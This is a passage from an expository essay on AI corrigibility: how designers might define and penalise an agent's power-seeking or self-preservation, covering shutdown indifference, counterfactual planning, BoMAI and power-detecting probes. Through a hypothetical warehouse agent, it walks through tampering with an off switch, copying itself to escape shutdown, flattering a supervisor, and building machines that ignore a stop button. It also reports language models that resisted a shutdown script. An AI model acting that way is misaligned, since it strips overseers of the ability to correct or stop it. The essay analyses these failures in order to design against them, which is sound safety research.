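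Ring and Orseau argue this for a special case, not as a general theorem. They also describe a knowledge-seeking agent, which doesn't reduce to a survival agent because staying intact doesn't guarantee that it learns anything. But it still has a reason to protect its code, since it needs the code to choose what to investigate.

In their 2012 paper, Orseau and Ring remove the outside device, so the environment itself computes the agent. Designers choose only the agent's initial bits, up to a maximum length. In one example, the world is like the Game of Life and the agent starts as a square of cells. Its utility is 1 as long as a critical part of it keeps a particular pattern, called its "heart", and 0 otherwise. Moving patterns called gliders can destroy the heart, so the best initial square is the one whose heart survives longest on average.

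The boundary between this agent and its surroundings may blur or disappear as soon as they interact, and the heart may drift away from its original cells. A definition of self-preservation therefore has to track the heart's pattern rather than its location. Designers would also have to decide whether the agent had survived if a collision left two hearts, or one heart with a cell missing. Orseau and Ring say that their framework allows formal discussion of what it means for an agent to live or die, and that the answer depends on where its boundary lies, but they leave the question open.

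Designers might count any successor with the same goals as the same agent, but then the agent has to check its successors' goals. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) explains why this is difficult. The agent's rules for reasoning about its successors must be strong enough to let it approve obviously good changes, but rules that are too strong can lead to contradictions, and the agent might then approve obviously bad changes.

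### Which programs is the universe running?

Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, offer a more general way for an agent to find itself in the world. Each of the agent's hypotheses covers both the results of computations and the state of the physical world. Different hypotheses can describe the physical state in different terms, such as particles or quantum fields. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform determines, roughly, which computations the physical universe is running.

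Roughly, the universe runs a program if the physical world would have to be different for the program to have a different output. A screen that displays the shortest delivery route depends on the output of a route-finding program, but a rock on the warehouse floor does not.

This only makes sense if the agent is uncertain about a program's output. If it is sure that 2 + 2 is 4, it can't consider how the world would differ if the sum came out otherwise, and the universe trivially counts as running the sum. Ordinary probabilities don't provide the right kind of uncertainty, because with them nearly every program counts as running all the time. The theory therefore uses sets of probability distributions, as Wyeth and Hutter do when they treat missing probability as ignorance.

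The theory could supply a definition of "still running" that doesn't mention a robot, a switch or any particular physics. The agent would identify itself with its program and predict whether the universe will keep executing it. An exact copy on an outside computer would count as the same program, so the agent couldn't escape a penalty on staying in operation by moving there. But a successor with one important line changed might be a different program, and a purpose-built helper certainly would be, as in the subagent objection to attainable utility preservation.

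Another difficulty is the monotonicity principle, under which, roughly, an agent can never consider a world worse because more computations run in it. But most people would prefer that no computer simulate someone in agony. A later comment under *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, apparently by one of its authors, calls this conflict the strongest objection to the theory. It is a particular problem for an exclusion, because a penalty on extra copies of the agent's program is a preference for fewer computations. Designers could give those copies no value in themselves, but the copies would still be useful for delivering parcels.

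### A boundary that depends on the description

A theory that locates the agent's program doesn't settle whether the agent is the program. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. On their account, an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that an observer must make an arbitrary choice before judging each condition, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

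The boundary between an agent and its surroundings can be ambiguous. In Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, an observer can treat the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Similarly, the boundary of an artificial agent might contain a whole neural network and its random-number generator, or only the network's last few layers. This choice can change quantities such as the optimal policy. Goals are also ambiguous. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees behaves exactly as if 20 degrees were its goal, so an observer needs a further principle to say that it has no meaningful goal.

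Abel and colleagues' argument affects any definition of self-preservation, though they don't discuss the subject. Charging the warehouse agent's battery is acquiring a resource if the agent's boundary contains only its program, but self-preservation if the boundary contains the whole robot. Replacing the program destroys the agent in the first case and repairs it in the second. An agent that could choose its own boundary could pick the one that gave its plan the smallest penalty.

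This doesn't rule out a definition. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, and speed limits still work because everyone measures speed relative to the road. Designers could choose a boundary and require the agent to use it. Abel and colleagues also call their argument purely philosophical and leave a precise definition of a frame and a formal proof to later work.

If they are right, however, the agent won't discover the correct boundary by improving its world-model, because there isn't one. Designers would have to translate their chosen boundary whenever the model changed, as they would a prohibition on a cell in de Blanc's corridor. Abel and colleagues mention choosing frames by how well they predict or explain a system's behaviour. Each new model would then come with its own boundary, but the boundary that predicts best might leave out a dormant copy of the program, even though that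 copy matters a great deal for safety.

### Comparing only histories of the same length

Thornley's proposal avoids much of this by changing which outcomes the agent compares. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out the Thornley theorem that makes this change attractive. The theorem concerns an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to press it. It assumes, among other things, that the agent cares only about what follows and not about whether it has tampered with the button, that its preferences are transitive, and that it plans by working backwards from later choices. Such an agent will reliably prevent a press if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and reliably cause one if it prefers what it expects after a press. Martin and colleagues' agent changes in the same way when its rewards go from positive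 to negative.

Thorstad questions whether an agent that prefers to continue will resist a request to stop. His dog would rather eat something it has found on a walk, but drops it when he asks. He distinguishes what an agent prefers unconditionally from what it prefers once someone has made a request. This is a fair point about obeying requests, but an agent with the dog's preferences might still try to avoid being asked.

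The theorem applies only if the agent has a preference between shutting down and continuing. Designers could try to make the agent value the two equally, as in a method called utility indifference, but adding a single parcel to either option would ordinarily give it a preference. Thornley's agent has no preference between histories of different lengths, even if a parcel is added to one of them.

Suppose the warehouse agent will run for either one day or ten. If it works, it delivers 100 parcels a day and has a 50 per cent chance of being switched off after the first day. If it spends the first day tampering with the switch, it delivers nothing that day but reduces this chance to 1 per cent.

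| | Parcels in a one-day run | Parcels in a ten-day run | Expected parcels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 100 | 1,000 | 550 |
| Tamper | 0 | 900 | 891 |

An ordinary expected-utility maximiser chooses by the last column, so it tampers. Thornley's agent ignores how likely each length is and compares the plans within each length. Working is better at both lengths, so the agent works. Nobody has to list the ways of tampering, because the agent rejects any method that yields fewer parcels than working at every length.

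Adding a constant to the agent's rewards also doesn't affect it. Subtracting 1 from the reward at each step lowers the value of every ten-step history by 10, so their order stays the same. The subtraction that made Martin and colleagues' agent suicidal changes only comparisons between histories of different lengths, which Thornley's agent doesn't make.

### Shutdown and length still need labels

Thornley's agent needs no general definition of power or self-preservation, but it does need to know when a history has ended and how long it was. Length seems unusually robust, because an agent can count its own steps whether its model contains atoms or quantum fields. But if it measures length in whole days, a run that ends at nine in the morning has the same length as one that ends at five that afternoon. The agent delivers more parcels if it runs until five, so it has a reason to keep the supervisor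 away from the switch until then. A finer measure of length removes this reason, whereas finer detail could distort POWER.

"Shutdown" is harder to define, as experiments with language models show. In a study that Thorstad discusses, Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen leading models to solve maths problems, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, they told the models that the next use of the command would run a shutdown script. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, all released in 2025, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

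| Instruction to the model | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with shutdown requests | 0% | 2% | 72% |
| Comply even if it interrupts the task | – | – | 67% |
| Shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | – | – | 2% |

The percentages are rates of resistance, and Thorstad gives only Grok 4's for the last two instructions. An interpretability team at DeepMind later told three leading models to comply by continuing to use the command, and their resistance disappeared. This suggests that the models resisted partly because they had been told to allow a shutdown but not which action would allow it. Thorstad thinks the original study is weak evidence of dangerous resistance, because it covers one task in which the models could do no significant harm. These results don't test Thornley's proposal, since the models weren't trained to lack preferences between lengths.

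Thorstad's main objection to technical solutions to the shutdown problem is the high "safety tax" they impose by making systems perform worse. The warehouse agent's battery shows how this could happen. Suppose the battery lasts two days and the agent can recharge it overnight without losing any deliveries. If a flat battery counts as shutdown, not charging leads to a two-day history and charging leads to a longer one. The agent has no preference between them, so it has no reason to charge. If a flat battery doesn't count as shutdown, the agent can compare two ten-day histories, one with 200 parcels and one with 1,000, and it charges. But it then also has a reason to stop the supervisor from turning it off by letting the battery run down.

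If an agent can copy itself, it is unclear whose shutdown ends the history. Suppose the agent spends its first day copying itself to an outside computer, and the supervisor switches off the original that evening. The copy delivers 100 parcels a day for the next nine days. If the history's length is the time the original ran, the agent compares two one-day histories, one where it copies itself and 900 parcels are delivered, and one where it works and delivers 100. It therefore copies itself.

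If the history continues until the last copy stops, the copying plan counts as a ten-day history. It is worth 900 parcels, less than the 1,000 from working for ten days, so the agent has no reason to copy itself. This repair requires the agent's model to recognise a copy wherever it runs, even if a few lines have been changed.

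## Can the exclusion go into the agent's beliefs instead of its utility?

Putting the exclusion into the agent's beliefs is attractive because, for example, a warehouse agent that saw no benefit in copying itself would have no reason to do it. Its designers would not need to define a copy to penalise one.

### Probability times utility

In symbols, with w standing for a possible world, a plan's expected utility is

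EU(plan) = Σ P(w) × U(plan, w)

A world drops out of this sum if either its probability or its utility is zero. If designers set the probability of a class of worlds to zero, they must scale up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. This multiplies the value of every plan by the same number, so the plans rank the same as if the designers had set the utility of those worlds to zero.

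Suppose the agent finds an old password that would let it disable the switch if the password still works. The agent believes there is a 30 per cent chance that it does, and trying it takes a day.

| | Value if the password works | Value if it doesn't | Ordinary agent | "Works" has zero probability | "Works" has zero utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver parcels | 526 | 526 | 526 | 526 | 368 |
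| Try the password | 900 | 426 | 568 | 426 | 298 |

The ordinary agent tries the password, and both edited agents deliver parcels. Each figure in the last column is 70 per cent of the one beside it. Both edits still require someone to sort the possible worlds by whether the password works.

The two edits match because the agent can't change whether an old password works, which makes the password working an "unriggable" event in Armstrong and O'Rourke's sense. The agent can influence whether the supervisor presses the switch, so that event isn't unriggable.

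### One belief instead of a list

If the agent is certain that nobody will ever press the switch, working is worth 1,000 parcels and disabling the switch is worth 900. The contractor, the outside copy and the false alarms are worth at most 850. This false belief therefore removes the agent's reason to choose any of these alternatives to working, without anyone having to list them.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, give a further reason to put the exclusion in the agent's beliefs rather than use a penalty. A penalised agent still searches for strategies that the penalty misses, and they think building a system that runs such a search is a mistake, even if the designers expect the search to fail.

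Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, gets the same behaviour without giving the agent a false belief. In his example, a person can blow up an AI if it misbehaves. The designers connect the detonator to a quantum measurement, which the agent can't influence and which nearly always sets off the explosives. They then change the agent's utility function. Take all the worlds with the same history up to the measurement, and let E₁ be those where the explosives go off and E₀ those where they don't. If u is the original utility of a world in E₁, and U(E) is the average utility of a set E, its new utility is

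v = u − U(E₁) + U(E₀)

With the correction, being blown up has the same average utility as surviving. Armstrong proves that the probability of an explosion makes no difference to the agent's decisions before the measurement. If the warehouse agent expected 1,000 more parcels after a failed shutdown and none after a successful one, the correction would make both outcomes worth 1,000.

In *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, a discussion of the idea, one reader points out that designers could get the same result by having the agent assign zero probability to worlds where the explosives go off. Both versions cover only the explosives, and the agent still wants money and keys. The reader adds that the person watching might have other ways to stop the agent, so it would still avoid alarming her and might seem cooperative until it had enough power to survive anything people could do.

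Armstrong also doubts that people could sort the possible worlds into groups with the same history. The agent could probably do it better, but he warns that letting it do so is potentially dangerous.

### When the agent can affect the press

Soares and colleagues apply the idea to an ordinary shutdown button, which the agent might influence. In their model, the agent takes an action a₁, sees whether anyone has pressed the button, and then takes a final action. It has a normal utility function, U_N, and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down. If nobody presses the button, it gets U_N. If someone does, it gets U_S plus a correction:

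f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

The expected utility of a₁ is then E[U_N | no press; a₁], whether or not anyone presses the button. The agent will provably shut down if someone presses it, but until then will act exactly like a U_N-maximiser that believes nobody will press it.

This agent has no reason to ensure that the machines it builds can also be shut down. Suppose the warehouse agent is writing software for a fleet of forklifts. It can deliver 99 parcels if the software obeys the button and 100 if the software ignores it. U_S is 0 if the forklifts stop after a press and −1,000 if they keep driving. With obedient forklifts, the correction is 99 − 0 = 99, so a press is worth 0 + 99 = 99. With disobedient ones, the correction is 100 + 1,000 = 1,100, so a press is worth −1,000 + 1,100 = 100. The agent therefore builds the disobedient forklifts to gain one parcel, and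 would do so however low U_S was when they kept driving.

The agent may also cause a press to "manage the news". In Soares and colleagues' example, a coin toss gives the agent a utility of 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If it only watches, its expected utility is 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. Once the arm is built, no press means the coin landed heads, so E[U_N | no press] is 10 and the agent builds the arm. In simulations of this example, *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) found that an agent with this kind of correction always takes the gamble, even at unfavourable odds. An agent that can't reach its own button might commit to doing damage after every bad outcome, so that people press the button for it.

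*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a simple version of the correction that compensates the agent with what it expects once it reaches a state where people can press the button. The agent may still prefer a route that avoids such states.

*Indifference utility functions* uses a different comparison. Designers leave a small chance that a press has no effect, and compensate the agent with what it would expect after a failed press. If the coin has landed tails, a failed press is worth 0, so building the arm is worth 5, the same as watching. But the formula needs two indicators, one for the press and one for whether it took effect.

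According to *Human Control* (2023), a version called causal indifference is based on what would happen if something outside the agent's control set the instruction. This also removes the benefit of the arm, because fixing the button at "not pressed" doesn't change the coin. The agent prepares for every instruction it might receive and avoids building helpers that people can't correct. But it has no incentive to keep people properly informed, so the warehouse agent might not mention a fault that would make the supervisor want to stop it.

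### Learning in one model and planning in another

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Koen Holtman confines the false belief to the agent's planning. The agent learns as accurate a model of the real world as possible. At each step, it builds a planning model that deliberately differs from the learned model in certain ways, finds the best action in the planning model, and takes that action in the real world.

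In his design for a stop button, pressing the button makes the agent's program issue only "do nothing" commands. The planning model leaves out this rule, so even if the agent predicts a press, it plans as if it could go on acting afterwards. It therefore has no direct reason to prevent the press.

Holtman also has the program stop the agent if the expected utility of its best plan exceeds a limit. He treats this expected utility as a measure of the agent's power, whether that comes from intelligence or resources. In the warehouse agent's planning model, ordinary work is worth 1,000 parcels, so designers might set the limit at 1,200. If the agent found a way to use the neighbour's forklifts and deliver 130 parcels a day, its best plan would be worth 1,300 and the program would stop it. The planning model also leaves out this limit, so the agent has no direct reason to stay below it.

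What designers must locate depends on the change they want to make:

| Purpose | What they must locate |
|---|---|
| Make the agent ignore the stop button | The signal that someone has pressed it, in the agent's real sensor data |
| Make it ignore future changes to its goal | The signal from the terminal where people enter goals, separated from the rest of the world |
| Score plans by parcels delivered | The predicted readings of the parcel counter |
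| Add an imaginary barrier around its computer | The computer and other physical objects, with their positions |

The stop button is easy to exclude because it acts on the program, so designers don't have to find it in the learned model. If the button cut power to the motors instead, the agent would learn that its commands have no effect after a press, and designers would have to find that fact in the model and remove it.

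To score plans, designers need a function that extracts predicted sensor readings from the model's states. Holtman notes that the rest of the model can be almost a black box. The model must also represent the agent's actions correctly. For example, it might predict the future by simulating the agent's own hardware and ignore the action the agent is considering. Holtman expects a preference for simple models and some random exploration to prevent this in most cases.

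Locating a signal doesn't protect the object that produces it. An agent that ignores the signal from the terminal may still take the terminal apart for scrap metal. It may also have indirect reasons to control the stop button. For example, if it considers threatening people into helping, its model may predict that the threats will work better once it has blocked their access to the button. Holtman also says that the general problem of stopping any helpers the agent has built is still unsolved.

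### Finding incentives in a diagram

Designers can check for some of these incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram, which has nodes for the agent's action, its utility and other variables. An arrow leads from each variable to those it directly affects. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) show in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* that, in a diagram with one decision, the agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if a path of arrows leads from its action through that variable to its utility. Holtman uses the same test and creates indifference by removing or redirecting arrows.

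Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) turn the test into a training method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call a part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, "delicate" if it is easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for. Their agent evaluates each action as if the delicate variables had the values they would have had after some default action, so it gets no credit for anything it achieves by changing them.

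Suppose the warehouse agent can write the supervisor a plain report or a flattering one. With the plain report, it delivers 100 parcels. The flattering report takes longer, so the agent delivers 5 fewer parcels at first, but the supervisor's increased trust later brings in 20 more, for a total of 115. An ordinary agent therefore flatters her. If the designers mark trust as delicate and make the plain report the default, the agent values the flattering report at only 95 parcels, so it writes the plain one.

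Unlike attainable utility preservation, this method doesn't penalise the agent for changing the supervisor's trust, so the agent may still change it as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues say the method is safe only if the delicate variable is also stable, meaning that unintended effects on it are unlikely to do harm. They compare such a variable to a puzzle box that opens easily if someone presses the right spots but not if they fumble with it at random. Proving that a real system is stable is still an open problem.

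The result also depends on which variables the designers draw. Suppose the agent's model improves and replaces "trust" with how much the supervisor likes the agent and how slowly she responds to alarms. Flattery affects both variables, and each accounts for 10 of the 20 extra parcels. If the designers' rule now covers only liking, flattery is worth 95 + 10 = 105 parcels, and the agent flatters her again. They could instead mark everything about the supervisor as delicate, but then the agent would get no credit for telling her that a lift has jammed.

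The agent also can't identify these path-specific effects by experiment beyond a single time step, as Farquhar and colleagues explain. It has to rely on causal assumptions to separate what flattery achieves through trust from what it achieves in other ways.

### What a false belief costs

An agent that plans as if nobody will switch it off makes bad plans when somebody might. Suppose the warehouse agent has ten days to fill a large order. It can deliver 100 parcels a day, or spend the whole time loading vans and deliver 1,100 parcels on the tenth day. If there is no risk of shutdown, loading the vans delivers 100 more parcels. But if the supervisor has a 10 per cent chance of switching the agent off each evening, the agent has only a 0.9⁹, or about 39 per cent, chance of surviving the nine evenings before the vans leave. Loading the vans then delivers about 426 parcels on average, while daily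 deliveries average about 651. An agent that ignores the risk will load the vans and deliver about 225 fewer parcels on average. If the supervisor switches it off before the tenth day, it will have delivered nothing and the vans will be left partly loaded.

The agent may also misjudge people. In Holtman's design for an agent with a goal terminal, the people in the planning model have a terminal that doesn't work. He reports simulations in which these people attack the agent because of the broken terminal, with complicated effects on its real-world behavior. Cancelling the value of money in the same way would cause a bigger problem, because an agent that believed money bought nothing would never buy a battery.

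Evidence can't correct a probability of zero, because Bayes' rule multiplies the earlier probability by how well the hypothesis predicted the evidence, and zero times anything is zero. Suppose the designers have given zero probability to worlds where the old password works. The supervisor asks the agent to test it three times, and each time the switch's control panel opens. The agent considers two explanations:

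- A guard is watching and opens the panel whenever the agent types the password. This had a probability of 1 in 10,000 before the tests.
- The panel opens by coincidence, with a chance of 1 in 1,000 each time.

Three coincidences have a probability of one in a billion, so the agent becomes almost certain about the guard. It then expects the panel to open whenever it types the password, and disabling the switch is worth 900 parcels again. The exclusion still applies to worlds where the password works, but the agent has found another explanation with the same practical result. An agent that never leaves its first ontology might do the same.

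An agent that gives those worlds zero utility would make the same choice, because it also ranks plans using only the remaining worlds. But it would know that the password works, and could say so if the supervisor asked. This is an advantage of editing the utility or the planning model without changing how the agent learns.

According to a reply in *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, a capable agent might work out that people had manipulated its prior, decide that this made it less effective, and try to change the prior back. If the evidence contradicts every hypothesis the agent still allows, it also has to divide zero by zero to update its beliefs. Changing the utility function instead doesn't completely avoid the division problem. If the agent learns that a shutdown is certain to succeed, Armstrong's formula requires the average utility of worlds with zero probability. He therefore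 recommends a quantum measurement, whose outcome the agent can't know in advance.

### Making the belief true

Designers could avoid these drawbacks by arranging the agent's surroundings so that power really is useless to it. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent called BoMAI that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and any remaining steps have a reward of 0. BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise only the reward for the current episode. It can't affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then the episode's rewards are fixed, so money or computers outside the room can't increase them.

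BoMAI still has to learn this. It might believe that its reward is the number the operator types, or the number stored in the computer's memory. Both hypotheses fit everything it has seen, as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. But if it believes the second, it might try to trick the operator into starting something outside that would later change the stored number. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a causal diagram with safe properties doesn't guarantee safe behaviour, because the agent's own model must have those properties too.

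The agent's prior therefore favours hypotheses in which the outside world is effectively frozen during an episode. Each hypothesis is a program that can use only ℓ cells of memory during an episode but unlimited memory between episodes. Its prior probability is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. A program that keeps track of the outside world during an episode should need more memory than one that waits until the episode is over to do so. With β = 1/2, needing 20 extra cells makes a program about a million times less likely.

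Cohen and colleagues call a model "benign" if the rewards it predicts don't depend on outside events that the agent's actions cause during the same episode. They prove that the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1 as β approaches zero. BoMAI also learns to earn at least as much reward as a human mentor, whom it consults less and less often.

BoMAI's designers don't have to find money, keys or an off switch in its model. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the work, Cohen and colleagues treat the model as a black box that may contain nothing people would recognise as a state of the world. The proof refers to "the outside world", but BoMAI never has to calculate it. Of these proposals, BoMAI comes closest to an exclusion that doesn't depend on the agent's ontology.

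The theorem assumes that the prior gives some probability to the true environment. The safety result also depends on the Space Requirements Assumption, which says that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory than the true one. This is plausible if the two models describe the room equally well and the one that isn't benign also describes the outside world. But a slightly inaccurate model might save memory on the room and use it for a crude account of events outside, and the assumption has to rule this out.

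Cohen and colleagues cite a public leaderboard of learning agents, where the better performers used more memory in larger environments. This is some evidence that larger systems generally take more memory to model, but it doesn't test the comparison the theorem depends on. The theorem also doesn't give the number of episodes BoMAI needs before it settles on benign models, and the algorithm needs far too much computation to run.

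The room also limits what the agent can do. BoMAI couldn't drive a forklift, but it could write a delivery schedule for the operator to carry out. It would still have a reason to influence the operator, because he decides its reward. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it would aim for convincing answers, which are correct only as far as the operator can recognise mistakes. They consider this a less dangerous failure, since people can discover a bad answer later and adjust the system. That is reasonable if the schedule is just slow, but less so if it gives a helper program all the keys to the warehouse.

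## Can the definition be taken from concepts the agent has already learned?

If BoMAI's operator knew what the agent expected a schedule to do, he could reject one that gave a helper program all the keys. Cohen and colleagues never inspect the agent's model, but designers of other agents could. A capable agent may already have learned a concept close to "power", from human writing or from its own planning. Designers could find this concept and apply the penalty to it, instead of writing a definition and translating it whenever the model changes. The agent's concept might also cover kinds of power that people haven't thought of.

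An agent's learned concepts can supply the definition only if the agent has a concept that people would call power, and that concept covers the dangerous cases. It must also keep covering them when the agent searches for plans with a low penalty, or when training rewards the agent for a low penalty. There is fairly good evidence that language models have such a concept, much less evidence that it covers the dangerous cases, and very little that it would still cover them under optimisation.

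### Asking what the model knows

One way to find a concept is to train a second network to answer questions about it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies this using the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond. A predictor takes camera footage and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. A planner searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of these actions may replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering somewhere, or it couldn't predict the footage correctly. The designers therefore add a "reporter", which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

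They train the reporter on cases that people can judge with confidence, but two very different reporters would do well in this training:

- A direct translator converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator checks which point has the diamond.
- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions.

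If people judge every training case correctly, the two reporters give identical answers and fit the data equally well. The human simulator fits better if people make mistakes. Suppose the warehouse staff label 1,000 plans by whether each one gained the agent power, and overlook a gain in 20 of them. The human simulator's answers match all 1,000 labels, while the direct translator's match only 980.

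Suppose the agent loses 400 parcels whenever the reporter answers yes to "did this plan gain the agent power?" The agent finds an update for the building's locks that would also restart the agent after any shutdown. Installing the update takes a day, so the plan is worth 900 parcels, and on camera it looks like routine maintenance. A direct translator answers yes, which lowers the plan's value to 500, so the agent goes back to ordinary work, which is worth 526. A human simulator answers no, because the staff would see nothing wrong, and the agent installs the update.

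Christiano and colleagues look for training data that would rule out the human simulator, and find a counterexample to each idea:

- An operator could devise tricky plans and label them herself, since she knows which software fault she exploited even if an onlooker would miss it. But the reporter could then simulate a better onlooker, who checks for every fault a person might think of.
- AI assistants could help people understand more before they label anything. But gradient descent, the gradual adjustment that trains a neural network, may acquire some knowledge much more cheaply than any process people can follow.
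- People could adopt the best model of the world that a computer search can find, and use it to label the data. But that model may contain nothing they recognise as a diamond or a robber.

The last counterexample is de Blanc's ontological crisis, except that people have the crisis instead of the agent. Christiano and colleagues think people might quickly recognise the right correspondence once they saw it, but want an account of how people would do this for any model. They also try other ways to make training favour honest reporters, and conclude that the methods they describe are insufficient.

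These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe one plausible case where it fails, so a counterexample doesn't show that training usually produces a human simulator. They find it plausible at first sight that training would produce a direct translator, because the predictor already has a model of the situation.

### Why power is harder to report than a missing diamond

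Christiano and colleagues limit themselves to clear questions about concrete things. "Would pressing this switch stop the agent?" comes fairly close to that standard, but "Did this plan gain the agent power?" often doesn't, because buying a pallet or borrowing a key for one shift is a borderline case. Designers could ask only the clear questions, but their list would have gaps, as a list of forbidden plans does.

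The predictor may also lack the relevant concept. An unused door code doesn't change the footage, so a predictor that has learned only to predict footage doesn't need to represent what the code makes possible. Designers could work this out by running the predictor on many imaginary plans that use the code. But they would then be calculating attainable utility, with all the choices about goals that involves, rather than using a concept the predictor had already learned.

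An agent that plans with the code is more likely to represent the code's uses. So is a language model, because it learns from text in which people often discuss who can do what to whom.

### Finding a direction for power

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou and colleagues (2023) looked for a concept of power in the language models of the time. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Researchers can treat this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If the model represents power in a simple way, situations with more power may lie further along some direction in this space.

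They found their direction in four steps:

1. They took an existing set of short scenarios, ranked by how much power each involves. The set is based on a 1959 classification and labels ten kinds of power: coercive, reward, legitimate, referent, expert, informational, economic, political, military and personal.
2. They gave the model each scenario, with an instruction to consider the amount of power in it, and recorded the activations at the last token.
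3. They paired the scenarios and subtracted one set of activations in each pair from the other. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then gave the direction along which these differences varied most.
4. They scored a new scenario by how far its activations lay along this direction.

The scores for power were correct 72.5 per cent of the time. The same method reached 81.0 per cent for the happiness of a scenario, 85.0 for morality, 90.7 for risk and 92.6 for probability. If each test has two possible answers, as the set-up suggests, guessing would score 50 per cent. So the models represented something related to power, but the method was less accurate for power than for the other four concepts.

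Zou and colleagues also tried to change how much power a model sought. They gave it the same text with instructions to play either a "power-seeking and immoral" or a "power-averse and moral" character, and recorded the difference in activations. They then trained a small addition to the model's weights that shifted its activations by this difference, towards one character or the other. The steered models played 30 games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text games that scores players for reward, power and immorality.

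| Model | Steering | Reward | Power | Immorality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-Chat, 7 billion parameters | Towards power and immorality | 16.8 | 108.0 | 110.0 |
| | None | 19.5 | 106.2 | 100.2 |
| | Away from both | 19.4 | 100.0 | 93.5 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat, 13 billion parameters | Towards power and immorality | 17.6 | 105.5 | 97.6 |
| | None | 17.7 | 105.4 | 96.6 |
| | Away from both | 18.8 | 99.9 | 92.4 |

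Steering away from power lowered the power score by about 6 per cent in the smaller model and 5 per cent in the larger one, with little or no loss of reward. Steering towards it had almost no effect on the larger model's power score.

The instructions combined power with immorality, so it is hard to say how much of this is about power. A model that simply became kinder might have taken less power as a side effect. The steering also didn't use the direction from the ranked scenarios, which had 72.5 per cent accuracy. According to the settings Zou and colleagues report, the shift came entirely from the difference between the two instructions. The games therefore don't show whether the direction from the ranked scenarios influences what a model does.

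In their tests on happiness, logistic regression, a common way to fit such a direction, gave the most accurate reading of any method they tried, but strengthening or weakening that direction had little or no effect on what the model wrote. Changing a different direction strongly affected the text, but removing it did not noticeably reduce accuracy, which suggests that the model had the same information elsewhere. A penalty on either direction could therefore miss the representation that the model uses to plan.

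### Does the concept cover the dangerous cases?

The ten kinds of power in the ranked scenarios mostly describe what people can do to or for one another. None covers staying in operation or having a copy on an outside computer. The direction might respond to these anyway, since networks often generalise beyond their examples, but testing its accuracy on more scenarios of the same kind wouldn't show whether it does. Zou and colleagues also found that pairs with very different amounts of power gave directions that generalised better. A direction that distinguishes well between a general and a private may still be poor at distinguishing between a key borrowed for one shift and a key kept for good.

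Zou and colleagues got better results in detecting a model's own inclination to seek power when they used a different contrast. They asked the model to pretend to be either "an ambitious, power-seeking" person or "a docile, power-aversive" one, and compared its activations in the two roles. The resulting indicator became active when a model wrote about threatening children with a gun to get money. But an agent doesn't have to sound ambitious to install an update that restarts it after shutdown. The matching indicator for immorality became active at the words "use the gun" even in harmless text, and Zou and colleagues suggest it may not reliably track intent.

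Designers could instead score a description of the agent's situation before and after a plan, and penalise any increase in the score. The description would have to mention whatever made the plan dangerous. Staff would include only what they noticed, as with a human simulator, while an agent writing its own description would have a reason to leave things out.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a method that needs no ranked scenarios. Its "Jacobian lens" estimates how a small change in a model's activations would affect the chance of each token appearing, now or later in the text, averaged over a thousand prompts. For any set of activations, it gives a ranked list of words the model is disposed to say. In safety tests, "leverage" and "manipulation" appeared on these lists even when the model's strategy wasn't explicit in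 its output. In a model trained to write malicious code, "secretly" and "trick" appeared.

This is better evidence than the 2023 experiments provided that models have concepts related to power and use them in their reasoning. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the representations found with the lens, models still wrote fluently but did poorly at more complex reasoning. An agent that worked out how to get around its off switch would probably use such representations to do it.

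But the basic lens finds only concepts that match a single token. It can find "leverage" but not "the supervisor now takes longer to reach the switch", although an extension covers some phrases. The lens also misses most of a model's features, and Anthropic reports that the features it does read aren't involved in most of what a language model does. The lens might therefore miss a gain in power that the agent never has to think about. And if Byrnes is right that a very good model of people doesn't need the concept of manipulation, a more capable agent might manipulate the supervisor without the word appearing on its list.

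### New contexts and further training

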